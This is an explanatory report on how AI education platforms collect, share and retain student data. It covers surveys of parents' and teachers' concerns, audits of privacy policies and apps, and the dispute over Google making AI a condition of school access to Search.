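# Student data privacy and transparency in privately owned AI education platforms

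## How AI learning platforms use student data and who controls them

AI education platforms are software that schools use to teach, test or supervise pupils. They rely at least partly on machine learning, and private companies own most of them. To work, the platforms need student data, meaning any information tied to an identifiable student. This includes names, grades, the questions a child types, the answers a model returns, records of clicks and pauses, and the laptop's identifying number. In 2026, a United States teachers' union body wrote contract terms that extend the definition to keystrokes and eye-tracking (Education Week, 2026).

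The average American school district used 2,982 different education technology tools in 2024–25, and the average student used 48, according to a count cited in *As surveillance grows, student privacy protections lag* (Hurkadli and Stewart, 2026). Not all of these tools contain AI, but each may come with its own supplier, database and user agreement, which the district has to review.

### The kinds of product

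The products fall into roughly five kinds, and some companies sell several in one package. Teachers use a learning management system, such as Instructure's Canvas or Google Classroom, to set assignments online, and pupils use it to hand in work and see their grades. Adaptive practice programs choose each exercise based on how the pupil did on the previous ones, so they have to keep a running record of answers, attempts and time taken. Chatbot tutors answer questions in ordinary language. The best known is probably Khanmigo, from the nonprofit Khan Academy, which expected to reach a million students with it, according to Axios' *AI in education's potential privacy nightmare*.

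Automated scoring software marks pupils' work or comments on it. Under MagicSchool's *privacy policy* (2026), for instance, the start-up's software can fetch pupils' documents from Google Classroom and, when the teacher asks, add suggested edits to them. Monitoring software tracks what pupils do on their screens and filters the web pages they open. In one survey that Hurkadli and Stewart cite, 88% of teachers said their school used some form of activity monitoring. In another, 42% said it continued off campus.

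Ownership varies by type of product. Learning management systems come mostly from large or long-established companies, while monitoring software often comes from specialists such as Securly. Google and Microsoft each sell classroom software, cloud servers and AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic, which develop AI models, now also deal directly with schools and universities.

Chatbot tutors and marking assistants often come from start-ups that don't own a large AI model. MagicSchool and Brisk Teaching build the interface and the teacher's controls, then pay a larger company each time its model answers. The nonprofit Khan Academy also relies on outside companies, listing Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft's version of OpenAI's service and OpenRouter as suppliers of its AI features.

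### What happens to one question

Suppose a 12-year-old in an American school asks a tutoring app for help starting an essay on *Macbeth* and mentions that she is late with it because her mother is in the hospital. Suppose also that the app uses MagicSchool's terms, rents its servers from Amazon Web Services (AWS) and uses an OpenAI model.

The company behind an AI learning app has information about a pupil before she types anything, because her teacher or school must first give her access. According to MagicSchool's *Notice of Magic School's Practices Relating to Children's Online Privacy*, a pupil who joins with a room code gives only her first and last name. If she signs in through the school's login system, the company also receives her email address and enrolment details such as her grade level and school ID. COPPA, the US federal law on online data from children under 13, normally requires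 a parent's consent, but the school can consent in the parents' place by signing up for the service, so her parents may never have agreed themselves. Pupils under 13 can use MagicSchool despite ChatGPT's minimum age of 13. MagicSchool tells schools that the limit does not apply to apps built on OpenAI's API, which lets other companies' software send requests to a model.

Under data protection law, the controller decides why and how to use data, and the processor handles the data on the controller's instructions. Here the school is the controller and the app company is the processor. If the girl's father wants to see or delete her question, he has to ask the school, because MagicSchool will not delete, change or disclose a child's information without the school's authorisation. These labels can overstate the school's control, since the processor designed the software, chose the suppliers and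 often drafted the terms.

When a student presses enter, the app company receives her text along with her IP address, her browser and operating system, the parts of the app she visits and the time of day. Her teachers can see information in her account, and so can other pupils if the school has switched on certain features. The company may use her text to fix faults and investigate misuse. MagicSchool sets no fixed limit on how long it keeps the text while the school remains a customer. After the contract ends, it deletes or returns the data within 60 days, as the school directs. Khan Academy's chief learning officer told Axios that it deletes Khanmigo chats after 365 days.

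MagicSchool makes different promises in different documents about training AI models on student data. Training means using data to build or change a model, whereas answering a student's question leaves the model unchanged. In its children's notice, the company rules out training on children's information "for general, commercial, or non-educational purposes", which leaves room for educational ones. In its privacy policy, written mainly for teachers, it rules out training on student data altogether. A parent would naturally open the children's notice and find the weaker promise. The difference matters because training is hard to undo. Hurkadli and Stewart point out that deleting data after a model has learned from them may not protect the student.

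AWS then stores the text as a subprocessor, a company to which the provider passes student data so that the service can run. According to AWS's *Data Privacy FAQs*, the customer, in this case the app company, controls the content, chooses the region where it is stored and can choose to control the encryption keys. AWS promises not to look at or use the content without the customer's agreement. It will hand over content under a binding government order and will notify the customer where the law allows. The school has no account with AWS, and if the app company sets the access controls badly, AWS treats that as the app company's responsibility.

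The tutoring company then sends the girl's question to OpenAI, but it doesn't have to include her name. Thinkverse, another tutoring company, forwards a student's message to OpenAI without profile or roster data. That is a sensible precaution, but OpenAI would still receive the sentence about her mother because it is part of the message.

OpenAI does not train on data from its API unless the customer opts in. By default, it keeps prompts and replies for up to 30 days in logs that it uses to detect abuse, or longer if the law requires it or if it needs them to prevent harm. Customers can apply for "zero data retention". If OpenAI approves, it does not store prompts or replies after processing them, though some features do not qualify. Even then, if its filters flag an image as possible child sexual abuse material, OpenAI keeps the image for manual review.

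MagicSchool states that its AI suppliers do not retain children's work. Under its policy for educators, however, the suppliers may keep data for up to 30 days. So if a teacher pastes a student's essay into their own free account, the supplier may keep a copy for that long.

The last group of recipients gets telemetry, which is technical data about how a product runs and how people use it, such as crashes, page loads and buttons pressed. These data are often not anonymous. Brisk Teaching's *Data Subprocessors* lists 22 companies. The analytics service Statsig receives device details, the features a person used, and contact information such as name and email address. Snowflake, which runs the data warehouse, receives every category of personal data except payment information. Brisk's list does not separate pupils from teachers, so some of these data may be about teachers only. Wayground, which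 runs a practice platform, marks whether each supplier processes student data, which makes its list far more useful to parents.

MagicSchool may remove identifying details from children's information, share the resulting de-identified data for lawful business purposes and keep them to improve its products after the school has left. It promises not to re-identify anyone, but someone may still be able to work out whom the data concern. For example, a classmate who read the *Macbeth* question without a name on it might well know who wrote it.

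Which promises apply also depends on whether data count as de-identified. Anthropic's *U.S. K-12 Data Processing Agreement* (2026) excludes de-identified data from its definition of student data. The teachers' union terms go further and bar using de-identified telemetry to train AI models, according to Education Week.

Everything so far assumes that the school has a contract. If the girl had asked a consumer chatbot her question at home, no school would have been the controller of her data. Axios reported that some consumer versions of ChatGPT and other chatbots have different training policies from the education versions. As Student Privacy Compass' *The EdTech Service Provider's Guide to Student Privacy* (2025) interprets FERPA, the federal law on education records, the law would probably not cover her question either, because no one collected it on a school's behalf.

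### How private control limits transparency

Trade secrecy is the first obstacle for a parent or teacher trying to trace a student's data. The law protects commercially valuable information that a company keeps secret, which can include the model, the hidden instructions an app adds to a pupil's question and the method used to calculate a score. Contracts can also keep evidence about privacy confidential. Under Anthropic's school contract, a district may see outside auditors' reports only on confidential terms. The district may also conduct its own audit of the company, normally no more than once a year and at its own expense, but may use the results only to confirm compliance or satisfy a regulator. These terms would leave a district little freedom to tell parents about any problems it found.

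Providers can also change the terms. MagicSchool promises schools advance notice of material changes, but treats a school's continued use as acceptance on behalf of its users. Student Privacy Compass warns against terms that a provider can amend without district approval, because the district then loses direct control over the data. A signed agreement helps protect schools from such changes. MagicSchool's notice leaves a school's contractual rights intact, and Anthropic's school contract allows the company to amend the data terms only as required by changes in data protection law.

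Schools find it harder to resist changes made by the companies that supply the AI models behind their apps. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, since June 2026 the company has kept prompts to its most capable models, and the replies, for at least 30 days, even when the customer uses the model through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud. Some eligible customers can still get zero retention for a limited time, but Anthropic may modify or withdraw that arrangement. An app company that has promised schools zero retention must therefore qualify for the exception, use other models or rewrite its promise. OpenAI also reserves the right to make models ineligible for zero retention for particular customers, on written notice. Schools are not parties to either company's arrangements with app companies.

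Each company in the chain of subprocessors answers by contract to the one above it, and the school usually has an agreement only with the first. Finding the subprocessors' names takes work. MagicSchool refers readers to its data agreement for the list, while Khan Academy publishes its list and may change it by updating the page. Anthropic gives a school 15 days to object to a new subprocessor and treats silence as consent. If the school objects, the two sides must look for a solution in good faith, but the school has no veto.

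Companies' descriptions of who handles student data can also go out of date. Brisk's founder, Arman Jaffer, told Axios in 2025 that the company used AWS and Microsoft's Azure to keep student data away from the model developers. Brisk's published list now names OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients of content created through the service.

How platforms use student data matters more because schools cannot easily leave them. Kelso, Soneji and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Shadow IT Use and Adoption in Educational Institutions*, surveyed 375 American educators who used apps their institution had not supplied. Two-thirds worked in schools and the rest in higher education. Sixty-two kept using apps they did not trust, because they saw no alternative or had come to depend on them. The survey recruited only people who used such apps, so it cannot show how common the problem is among teachers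 generally. Leaving is harder for a district than for a teacher who chose an app individually. To replace a learning management system, a district has to move years of coursework and grades and retrain its whole staff, which weakens its threat to leave.

### The case for confidentiality

Companies have reasons for secrecy, and some are good. Attackers can use a detailed account of a system's defences. If a start-up rents its AI model, any competitor can rent the same one, so much of what the start-up owns is the instructions and design around the model. Pupils also exploit what they know about a system, so if they know a scoring program rewards long sentences, they will write long sentences. A test publisher that reveals its questions has to write new ones.

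Model developers also justify keeping prompts on security grounds. OpenAI explains in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that some serious misuse can be detected only by comparing several interactions, which is impossible if no requests are retained. Anthropic gives the same reason for its 30-day retention rule. The danger is real, but OpenAI is testing an alternative to storing prompts for a month. Its system automatically scans related requests while the content stays in storage the customer controls, and reports only the type and severity of a problem to OpenAI.

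These arguments justify keeping code, security measures and marking rules private. They do much less to justify not disclosing who receives the data and how long they keep it, which are likely to be a parent's first questions. Brisk, Khan Academy and the curriculum publisher Amplify all publish their supplier lists online.

### Four concerns and the reach of the law

Disputes over these platforms center on four issues. Access concerns who can see a student's data, including whether the family can. Storage concerns where the data are kept and for how long, and security concerns whether they are safe from theft. Explainability is how much a person can learn about why an AI system gave a particular output, such as a low mark or an alert to the head teacher.

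No level of law covers all four for every pupil. Internationally, the European Union's GDPR binds controllers and processors, including foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU, but it does little for a pupil in Ohio. US federal law applies in every state but has large gaps. FERPA binds schools that take federal money and reaches providers only indirectly. Its main penalty, the loss of that money, has been applied "exactly zero times", as Elizabeth Laird of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Axios. COPPA does bind companies, but it protects only children under 13, so the girl with the *Macbeth* essay will lose its protection on her next birthday. State laws can regulate providers directly and cover teenagers too. More than 20 states have followed California's model, according to Student Privacy Compass, but their definitions differ, and a provider that complies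 with one state's law may still break another's.

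## What parents and teachers worry about and what outside audits have found

The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights nonprofit in Washington, has surveyed Americans about student data since 2020. *Hand in Hand* (Laird, Dwyer and Quay-de la Vallee, 2025) reports on the latest survey, of 1,018 parents and 806 teachers of pupils in grades 6 to 12. It was conducted online between June and August 2025, with quotas and weights to match each group nationally. Of the parents, 69% were concerned about the privacy and security of data that their child's school may collect and store, compared with 35% of teachers.

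Some of that gap may come from the wording. Slides from an earlier round (CDT, 2023) show that the survey asked teachers how much they "worry" and parents how "concerned" they are, and people can easily be concerned about something without worrying about it. The gap is narrower for data held by companies, where the survey asked both groups about worry.

| CDT survey, United States, 2025 | Parents | Teachers |
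|---|---|---|
| Concerned or worried about the privacy and security of data the school may hold | 69% | 35% |
| Worried about companies having access to data from AI classroom tools | 67% | 54% |
| Worried about AI tools giving teachers inaccurate or incomplete information | 67% | 59% |
| Agree that parents should be able to opt their child out of AI tools before a class uses them | 72% | 43% |
| Say the school monitors pupils' online activity | 50% | 89% |

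In the last row, a quarter of parents believed that their child's school does no monitoring, and another quarter did not know. Many parents don't know that monitoring happens, so they can't be worrying about it. Among teachers at schools with monitoring, 29% said it extends to pupils' own devices.

### Access

Other polls also find that parents dislike companies having their children's data. In the 2025 PDK poll on American attitudes to public education, nearly seven in ten parents opposed giving AI software access to pupils' grades, assessment data or other personal information (Prothero, *Americans Grow More Skeptical of AI in K-12 Schools, Poll Finds*, 2025). Taken literally, this would rule out every adaptive practice program, including those that some of these parents' children probably use.

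European parents are at least as uneasy. *What Kids and Families Think About AI Across the EU* (Della Volpe, Arthur and colleagues, 2026) surveyed parents and teenagers in Denmark, the Netherlands, Poland and Spain for Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that advises families on technology. In the survey, 86% of parents and 72% of teenagers were concerned about unauthorised collection of personal information, and only 8% of parents were confident that AI companies put teenagers' safety first. But the survey covered AI in general rather than AI in schools, and at least 84% of parents were concerned about each of the six harms it listed, so the 86% may reflect a general distrust of AI more than a specific fear about data.

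Parents also worry about government access to student records. In CDT's survey, 66% were concerned about schools sharing grades, attendance or discipline records with immigration enforcement, and 17% of teachers said their school or district had done so in the past year. The 17% reflects what teachers believe, and they may not know what the district office sends.

### Storage and security

Parents' views on storage are harder to determine. CDT's main question combines collection, storage, privacy and security, so a parent who answers "concerned" may fear hackers or records that are never deleted. In February 2026 the National Parents Union (2026), an American advocacy group, asked 1,511 parents of public school pupils five more detailed questions about education platforms. About two-thirds wanted more done on each point, including 65% on protecting the privacy of students' data and 67% on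 telling parents how companies may use that data. None of the questions was about how long companies keep it.

Of the teachers CDT surveyed, 23% said their school had suffered a large-scale data breach in the 2024–25 school year. The figure was 28% among teachers who used AI in many ways and 18% among those who used it in few ways or not at all. CDT presents breaches as a risk that rises with AI use, but the survey cannot show that AI caused any of them. A school that buys more software, with or without AI, has more places from which data can leak, and teachers who use a lot of technology may be more likely to hear about a leak.

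### Explainability

Pollsters have rarely asked parents about explainability. The closest question is from May 2026, when the National Parents Union (2026) polled another 1,527 parents and 84% said schools should disclose whether and how staff use AI, with grading given as one example. Such disclosure could tell parents that a program marked an essay without telling them why it gave the essay a C.

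A parent with a question about an AI tool's result will normally ask the teacher, but few teachers have been trained to check these tools. In CDT's survey, 45% of teachers said they had used AI grading tools, but only 17% had been trained to check AI systems, for example by reviewing the grades they assign. Even fewer, 14%, had learned what to do when a tool's results seem wrong or biased. Over the year, 23% of teachers had seen an AI system at their school fail to work as described, treat students unfairly, or damage the community's trust.

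### What schools tell parents

In CDT's survey, 20% of parents said their child's school had asked for their views on its use of AI. The figure was 30% in the National Parents Union's February poll, which also included parents of younger children. In that poll, 37% of parents said the school had given them information about its AI policies and 47% said it had not.

In CDT's survey, the three topics parents most often wanted to hear about were how the school will protect students' privacy when it uses AI tools, the rules for using AI on assignments, and the general risks of AI. Between 15% and 21% of parents had received information on each. Morning Consult's *AI Readiness in U.S. Schools* (2026), a poll of 1,029 parents that IBM commissioned in July 2026, found that 20% reported clear guidance on how schools were teaching AI literacy, while 77% thought parents should be involved in it.

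In the National Parents Union's May poll, 64% of parents gave their child's school an A or a B for communicating clear policies on technology and AI. That is hard to reconcile with the 37% who said in February that they had received any information about AI policies. Parents may have been thinking of phone rules, or they may grade generously, since 64% was the lowest of the nine scores they gave. Also in February, 16% preferred to leave decisions about AI tools to the school, while 39% wanted to be involved but said they needed more information first.

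Informing parents can be simple. Education Week (2026) described a Massachusetts high school whose principal held a parents' night on the school's AI policy, which the whole district later adopted.

### Privacy compared with other worries

In December 2025, more than a quarter of surveyed parents named cheating and plagiarism as their greatest concern about AI in their child's education, ahead of data privacy. Child Trends' *Parents Want Schools to Teach Responsible AI* (2026) reports these results from 720 parents and carers of 12- to 18-year-olds in a panel of randomly selected American households. This is a sounder sample than the National Parents Union's online samples, which were not random. The parents split almost evenly on whether AI would help (34%) or harm (36%) their child's education in the long run.

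Polls by groups that have taken a position in the debate need to be read more carefully. In September 2026, New York City's school system had just banned AI through grade 8 for the school year. The Institute for Family Studies' *Parents Support Pausing AI in Schools By 3-to-1* reported that 75% of parents supported a pause and 25% opposed one. The National Parents Union announced on its polling website, *Protect and Prepare, Not Ban and Abandon* (2026), that parents "don't want bans". Yet 71% of the 1,528 parents in its own September poll supported banning students' use of chatbots during the school day, so the two polls' results differ less than their headlines suggest. In the same poll, 77% wanted schools to teach students to use AI effectively, and 86% wanted to ban technology companies from "harvesting" children's data. "Harvesting" is a loaded word, and a question about "collecting"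 data might have had less support.

Some fears seem exaggerated. In the four European countries, 20% of parents thought teenagers used AI for companionship, but only 5% of teenagers said they did. Parents also underestimated ordinary uses, such as looking up facts. CDT's American figure is higher, with 42% of high school students saying that they or a friend had used AI as a friend or companion. Because the question includes friends, one teenager with a chatbot companion could account for several yes answers. Teenagers may also be reluctant to admit to using AI this way, which would make the European figure too low.

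Many families and teachers also value the technology. In the National Parents Union's May poll, 74% of parents said their child's school used computers and tablets about the right amount. In its February poll, 20% of parents thought the potential benefits of AI in schools outweighed the downsides, 18% thought the opposite, and 52% called them about equal. Among the teachers CDT surveyed, 69% agreed that AI tools help them improve their teaching and 59% that AI lets students learn in a more personalised way. Mothers surveyed by the research firm Count on Mothers were more cautious. *Moms Across the Political Spectrum Urge Caution on AI in Schools* (Klein, 2026) reports that about a third were open to AI in schools if there were proper oversight and safety standards.

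### What privacy policies promise

Surveys measure how worried parents are, which may not match how careful a company is with student data. Outsiders can start to assess the companies themselves by reading their privacy policies, which are public.

*In the Fine Print* (Barud, Henne and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the London School of Economics, examines ten education technology providers popular in the UK. The researchers turned the requirements of the UK and EU GDPR into 44 questions, such as whether a policy gives the legal basis for using data, explains the right to have data erased, or mentions transfers to other countries. They first read a selection of policies themselves. They then had ChatGPT answer each question with a yes or no and a supporting extract, and legal experts checked its answers.

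The manual reading found six common gaps. Policies described their safeguards in general terms, and some promised to collect as little data as possible without explaining how. Some were vague about storage. Maths-Whizz, for example, promised to keep data no longer than necessary but gave no period. Some did not clearly identify who receives the data. The plagiarism-checking company Turnitin mentioned hosting and analytics suppliers but did not name them or list the data they receive. Policies were also unclear about transfers abroad, about data obtained from sources other than the user, and about whether software alone makes decisions about users. The last gap matters for explainability because a family can hardly question an automated decision if they don't know one was made.

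These findings support parents who say they cannot find out who receives their child's data or how long a company keeps it. They do not show how common each gap is, because Barud and colleagues do not report how many of the ten providers had it, and ten providers are too few to describe the market.

The researchers did publish scores from a separate test, which used software from Terms of Service; Didn't Read, a volunteer project that grades the fine print of websites from A to E. The software searches a policy for more than 100 kinds of statement, such as "Your personal data is not sold", and volunteers check what it finds. Of the five education services with published results, Lexia got a C, Doodle a D, and Century Tech, Educake and Quizlet an E. Quizlet's documents contained 20 statements that the project considers good for users, 35 bad and two very bad. The grades are a rough guide at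 best, because the project designed them for websites in general, its scoring rests largely on intuition, and nobody checked for statements that the software had missed.

ChatGPT was not a reliable substitute for the legal experts. For Doodle's policy, it got 28 of the 44 answers right, and most of its mistakes made the policy look worse than the experts thought it was. For Maths-Whizz, it got only four to eight right, depending on the document, partly because the company had split its information between a general policy and separate statements for teachers, parents and pupils, and ChatGPT assessed each one separately. The paper dates from February 2025, and newer models might do better, but a parent who opens only one of the documents would also miss information in the others.

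Even a perfect reading of a policy would reveal only what the company promises. If the policy doesn't mention automated decisions, the company may be hiding them or may not make any. A company may also break a clear promise. Barud and colleagues therefore recommend outside audits that examine a company's records and security measures. These audits would need the company's cooperation.

### What the apps send

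Technical tests can reveal some data practices that privacy policies omit. The best-known early example is Human Rights Watch's 2022 investigation of online learning products that 49 governments had endorsed during the pandemic. Human Rights Watch concluded that 89% of the products put children's rights at risk or infringed them, often by giving advertising technology companies access to children's data. Some of the products have since changed or disappeared, so the findings are better evidence of how little governments checked in an emergency than of what apps do now.

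Internet Safety Labs, an American nonprofit that tests software, carried out a larger study of US schools in 2022. It randomly sampled 13 schools in each state and the District of Columbia, 663 in all with about 456,000 students, and listed the technology that the schools recommended or required. *Testimony for Vermont H.650* (LeVasseur, 2026) reports that the group identified 1,722 apps and scored 1,357 of them.

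*Measuring Privacy Risks in Mobile Apps at Scale* (LeVasseur, Simpson and Mandavkar, 2024) outlines two ways the testers looked for evidence of data sharing. They checked each app for software development kits, which are ready-made code from other companies that can send data back to those companies. They also recorded network traffic to see which servers each app contacted while someone used it during the test.

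THE Journal's *96% of School Apps Send Kids' Personal Data* (2022) reported that 96% of the apps shared children's personal information with third parties. That supports the worry about companies' access, but the figure may sound worse than it is because it includes both advertising networks and companies that record crashes. The finding about advertising is more troubling. THE Journal's *Majority of School Apps Advertising to Kids Even In SOPIPA States* (2023) reported that the group found widespread advertising in school apps even in states with student privacy laws modelled on California's, and that privacy certifications often did not make apps any safer. Barud and colleagues also found advertisements in the free version of Quizlet in Britain, some of them for gambling sites.

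Companies could fairly object that Internet Safety Labs did not test the versions of apps that schools buy. It had access only to the off-the-shelf versions, which anyone can download (Education Week, 2023). A version under a school contract may have no advertising and share much less data. The group replied that about eight in ten of the apps schools recommend are off-the-shelf. Its later reanalysis, *2022 K-12 Edtech Benchmark Revisited* (2025), found that unvetted off-the-shelf apps outnumbered licensed ones two to one. On either figure, pupils use many apps that no school contract covers. Government Technology also reported that most districts did not vet all the technology students used or talk to parents about possible privacy problems, which supports parents' complaints about schools.

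The study's age is a bigger problem for judging AI platforms. The group collected the data in 2022, before chatbots were common in classrooms, and was still presenting them to Vermont's legislators in February 2026. The study also left out products that run in a web browser, which is how many pupils reach a chatbot on a school laptop.

A new traffic test would still miss much of what happens to a question sent to an AI tutor. If the girl with the *Macbeth* essay used the app on a test device, the testers could see her message go to the tutoring company and any device details go to an analytics company. They could not see the tutoring company pass her message to OpenAI, because that happens between the two companies' servers. They also could not see whether anyone deleted the message after 30 days or used it to train a model. Parents have only the companies' promises on these points, unless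 a regulator or an auditor with access to the servers checks them.

Security also depends largely on what happens on those servers, so the data thefts at PowerSchool and Canvas are stronger evidence for parents' fears than any of these app tests. As for explainability, an outsider could learn something about how a scoring program works by submitting the same essay several times with small changes and comparing the marks. This requires access to the program and a set of essays, but no child's data.

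## Google's decision to tie school Search access to AI

In many American schools, Google supplies the pupils' laptops, the software teachers use to set work, and the search engine. The laptops are Chromebooks, cheap machines built around a web browser, and the software is Google Workspace for Education, which includes Gmail, Docs and Google Classroom. Google can therefore change what millions of pupils use, and what data it collects from them, by changing a setting. In August 2026, it did this to switch on its AI chatbot, Gemini, for many pupils. In November, it announced that schools wanting no AI at all would have to give up Google Search.

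### Google's share of the classroom

The figures for Google's share of schools measure different things. According to an Associated Press report published by ABC News, *Google faces lawsuit from parents over AI in schools* (2026), about 80% of US classrooms have Chromebooks. That figure may count a room with three Chromebooks the same as a room with thirty. Rogelberg (2026), in *Schools blocking AI from student computers will now lose access*, cites a New York Times figure that Chromebooks made up more than half of the devices going to classrooms by 2017. Rogelberg also reports that education accounted for 60% of the Chromebook market in 2025, but this measures how much Google's laptop business depends on schools rather than how much schools depend on it.

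The usual figure for Google's school software is 150 million users. *Google will cut off search access for students* (Ortutay, 2026) attributes it to Google, which counts students and teachers who use Google Classroom worldwide. According to ABC News, the parents who sued Google in December refer in their complaint to more than 150 million students who use Google products in schools. Both could be true, since "Google products" covers more than Classroom. But if the parents' lawyers took their number from Google, they have counted the teachers as students. Neither figure shows what share of American schools use Google's software.

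Google has commercial reasons to attract pupils early. Rogelberg quotes an internal presentation from November 2020 that promised "loyalty early, and potentially for life". A Google spokesperson said the documents mischaracterised the company's work.

### From on by default to off by default

Google had planned to turn on Gemini a year earlier. *Google Workspace for K-12*, a guide from LHRIC, a regional school technology centre in New York State, passed on a warning that Gemini would be turned on for existing customers unless they opted out by 1 August 2025. In *What to know about Google turning on Gemini for schools*, Torney, who runs AI assessments at Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute, says Google did not follow through at the time.

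Google used to limit the Gemini features in Classroom to users aged 18 and over, according to an earlier version of its help page for administrators, *Manage access to Gemini in Classroom*. Google has since rewritten the page, and the features are now on by default for all ages. SmarterArticles' blog post *Google Gemini in Classrooms* (2026) dates the change to 10 August 2026 on the web and a week later on mobile devices. Pupils then found a Gemini tab in Classroom that could turn course materials into flashcards, write practice quizzes and help with assignments.

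Education Week reported that the tab appeared only in districts that had already given students the Gemini app or Gemini Notebook, a related study tool, so the change was narrower than some headlines suggested. Gemini stayed off in districts that had switched it off for students. Still, districts that had approved a separate app had not necessarily agreed to put a chatbot next to every assignment, and Torney notes that several administrators learned of the change only afterwards.

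Politicians from both parties objected. In late October, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, asked Google to explain its research (Keith, 2026, *Hawley, Blumenthal Press Google on AI Risks in Schools*).

On 3 November, Google's vice president for education, Chris Phillips, published a blog post, *Designing responsible AI for learning* (2026), announcing new school controls that reverse the default. *Google will cut Search for K-12 students* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Gemini, Gemini Notebook, Gemini in Classroom and Google Search will all be off for school pupils until an administrator turns them on, and that the school can turn on each one separately. Google gave no date in the post, but the New York Times reported that the change would come early in 2027.

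Schools can have Search without the Gemini chatbot, but Search will still contain AI. Google's ordinary results page now often opens with an AI Overview, a summary written by a model, and offers AI Mode, which lets users converse with the search engine. On school accounts, Google plans to replace the Overviews with Guided Learning, which takes pupils through questions and examples before they reach an answer. *Google promises to stop doing students' homework for them* (Meltzer, 2026) quotes Phillips as saying that if schools simply want AI off, "they have the choice to not have search on at all". Pupils at a school that makes this choice will see a message from their school that Search is unavailable, although it was Google that made AI a condition of having Search.

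### The New York and Los Angeles moratoria

The condition matters most to districts that have already restricted AI. In September, New York City and Los Angeles, the two largest districts in the country, each announced a one-year moratorium on pupils' use of generative AI, software that produces text, images or other content. Ortutay reports that both moratoria apply to elementary and middle schools. Rogelberg reports that New York's runs through eighth grade, when most pupils are 13 or 14. Middle school in Los Angeles normally ends at the same grade. On these accounts, neither moratorium covers high school students.

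Both bans cover generative AI tools, whoever makes them. They apply to use by pupils, so a teacher could still draft a lesson plan with a chatbot. They probably don't cover a maths program that only picks the next exercise, because it generates nothing.

Los Angeles also disabled Google's AI Mode on the laptops it issues to students at the start of the school year, and AI Overviews in November. ABC News mentions no grade limit for either block, which suggests that both cover high school students too and so go further than the district's moratorium. Staff kept their access to AI Mode.

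If Google makes its change early in 2027, New York City's moratorium will still have months left. The city would have to leave Search off for younger pupils or make an exception to the moratorium. It might be able to turn Search on only for high schools, since Google already lets administrators set Gemini access by group.

### What an administrator can switch off

Google tells its critics that schools are in control, which is largely true for Gemini itself. Google's quick-start guide for administrators (2026) explains how to turn the Gemini app, Gemini Notebook and Gemini in Workspace on or off, for everyone or for chosen groups. Administrators can also search pupils' Gemini conversations in Vault, Google's archive for schools and businesses, and export the results.

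According to a June 2026 launch guide from Google, administrators can also open "temporary" chats in Vault, even though these do not appear in the pupil's own history. There are good reasons for this, such as investigating bullying. But a 14-year-old who picks a temporary chat to ask about something embarrassing may well not realise that the school can read it.

In the paid editions, an administrator can turn Gemini off in Drive, where users store files. But if Gemini is still on in Gmail, a user can ask it there about a file in Drive, according to Google's instructions. An administrator who wants to keep the chatbot away from pupils' files would have to turn it off in the other apps as well. Torney found that once Gemini is on, administrators cannot stop pupils from using it to talk about personal or mental health problems.

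Schools have had much less control over AI in Search. According to Meltzer, Google has not let them disable AI Overviews, and turning off AI Mode has required difficult technical workarounds.

### Different data terms for Gemini and Search

Google calls Gemini in school accounts a core service. According to Rijo, Google stated in a report accompanying the November announcement that its core education services do not sell student data or use it for advertising or to train generative AI models. Common Sense Media's reviewers, who are otherwise critical of the school version of Gemini, found that it protects student data better than the consumer version.

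Search is an additional service, so the promises about core services do not automatically cover it. Google's *History and Personalization in Search services for Workspace for Education users* describes settings that began to reach school accounts in November. When the history setting is on, Google saves a signed-in pupil's searches, information from sites visited through its search services, and the AI's responses. It can also save images, files, audio recordings and the device's general location. Google uses the history to tailor its services, for example by fitting an explanation to a pupil's earlier science questions. Torney describes the settings as opt-out, meaning they are on unless someone turns them off.

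Google promises on the same page not to train generative AI models on this history, but it does not repeat its promises about sale and advertising there. Although this does not mean that Google sells pupils' searches, a school should check which terms apply before assuming that Search has the same protection as Gemini.

Pupils also have an option for controlling their search history that their schools lack. An administrator can disable personalised recommendations for pupils under 18, but this neither stops Google from saving their history nor deletes what it has saved. To stop the history of web searches, the administrator has to turn off access to the Search and Assistant service altogether. A pupil can turn off or delete the history in the account settings and still use Search.

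The search history settings may be a bigger privacy problem than the AI summaries. A school that turns on Search for research in 2027 will also let Google keep a record of each pupil's research unless that pupil opts out. Google expects to launch the history settings in the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area in 2027. Regulators there have been stricter, as Denmark's orders on Google in schools show.

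### The tying argument

Critics accuse Google of tying, the antitrust term for when a seller with power over one product makes customers take a second product to get the first. Here, schools would have to take Google's AI to get the Search product that contains it. Lina Khan, a former chair of the FTC, wrote that Google was "using its search monopoly to coerce schools into adopting AI". New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, made a very similar accusation. The word "monopoly" has some legal backing, because a federal court ruled in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in general search.

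On 1 December, nearly 40 members of Congress, led by Democrats Becca Balint, Greg Casar and Pramila Jayapal, signed a letter asking the Justice Department and the FTC to investigate Google, according to *Dem Lawmakers Accuse Google of Strong-Arming Schools and Demand a Federal Investigation* (Charles, 2026). They raised concerns about student safety as well as competition (Common Dreams, *Dems Call for DOJ Probe of Google Effort*, 2026). ABC News quotes their argument that Google appears to be using its dominance in search to get ahead of other companies that offer AI tutoring. This worry is plausible because a district has less reason to pay for Khanmigo or one of its competitors if the search box already contains a free tutor.

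The lawmakers' accusation that Google is forcing Guided Learning into Google Classroom is a weaker part of their letter, because under the November plan a school can turn on Search and leave Gemini in Classroom off. They also complained that Google treats pupils "as guinea pigs" because it is still refining Guided Learning. Nearly all software changes after release, so a more useful question is whether Google tested the feature properly before giving it to children.

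In the United States, a plaintiff who alleges illegal tying generally has to show that the two products are separate, that the seller has market power over the first, that it forces customers to take the second, and that the tying affects a substantial amount of trade in the second. Google disputes that the products are separate. Phillips told the New York Times that "Search and A.I. are deeply integrated", and told Meltzer that Google cannot just turn the AI off.

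AI is in one sense part of Search, since search engines have long used machine learning to interpret queries and rank pages. The schools object to the AI-written answers, and nobody is asking Google to remove the machine learning used for ranking and interpreting queries. American courts decide whether two products are separate largely by looking at whether customers want them separately, and at least some districts plainly want search results without AI answers. Eisha Buch of Common Sense Media argued that Google could let schools turn off AI Overviews and keep Search.

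The Los Angeles school district, which has about half a million students, disabled AI Overviews on school-issued devices in November, and its students kept using Google Search. This counts against any claim that Search and its AI summaries are inseparable. It also shows that Torney exaggerated in writing that no administrator could turn off the AI in Search.

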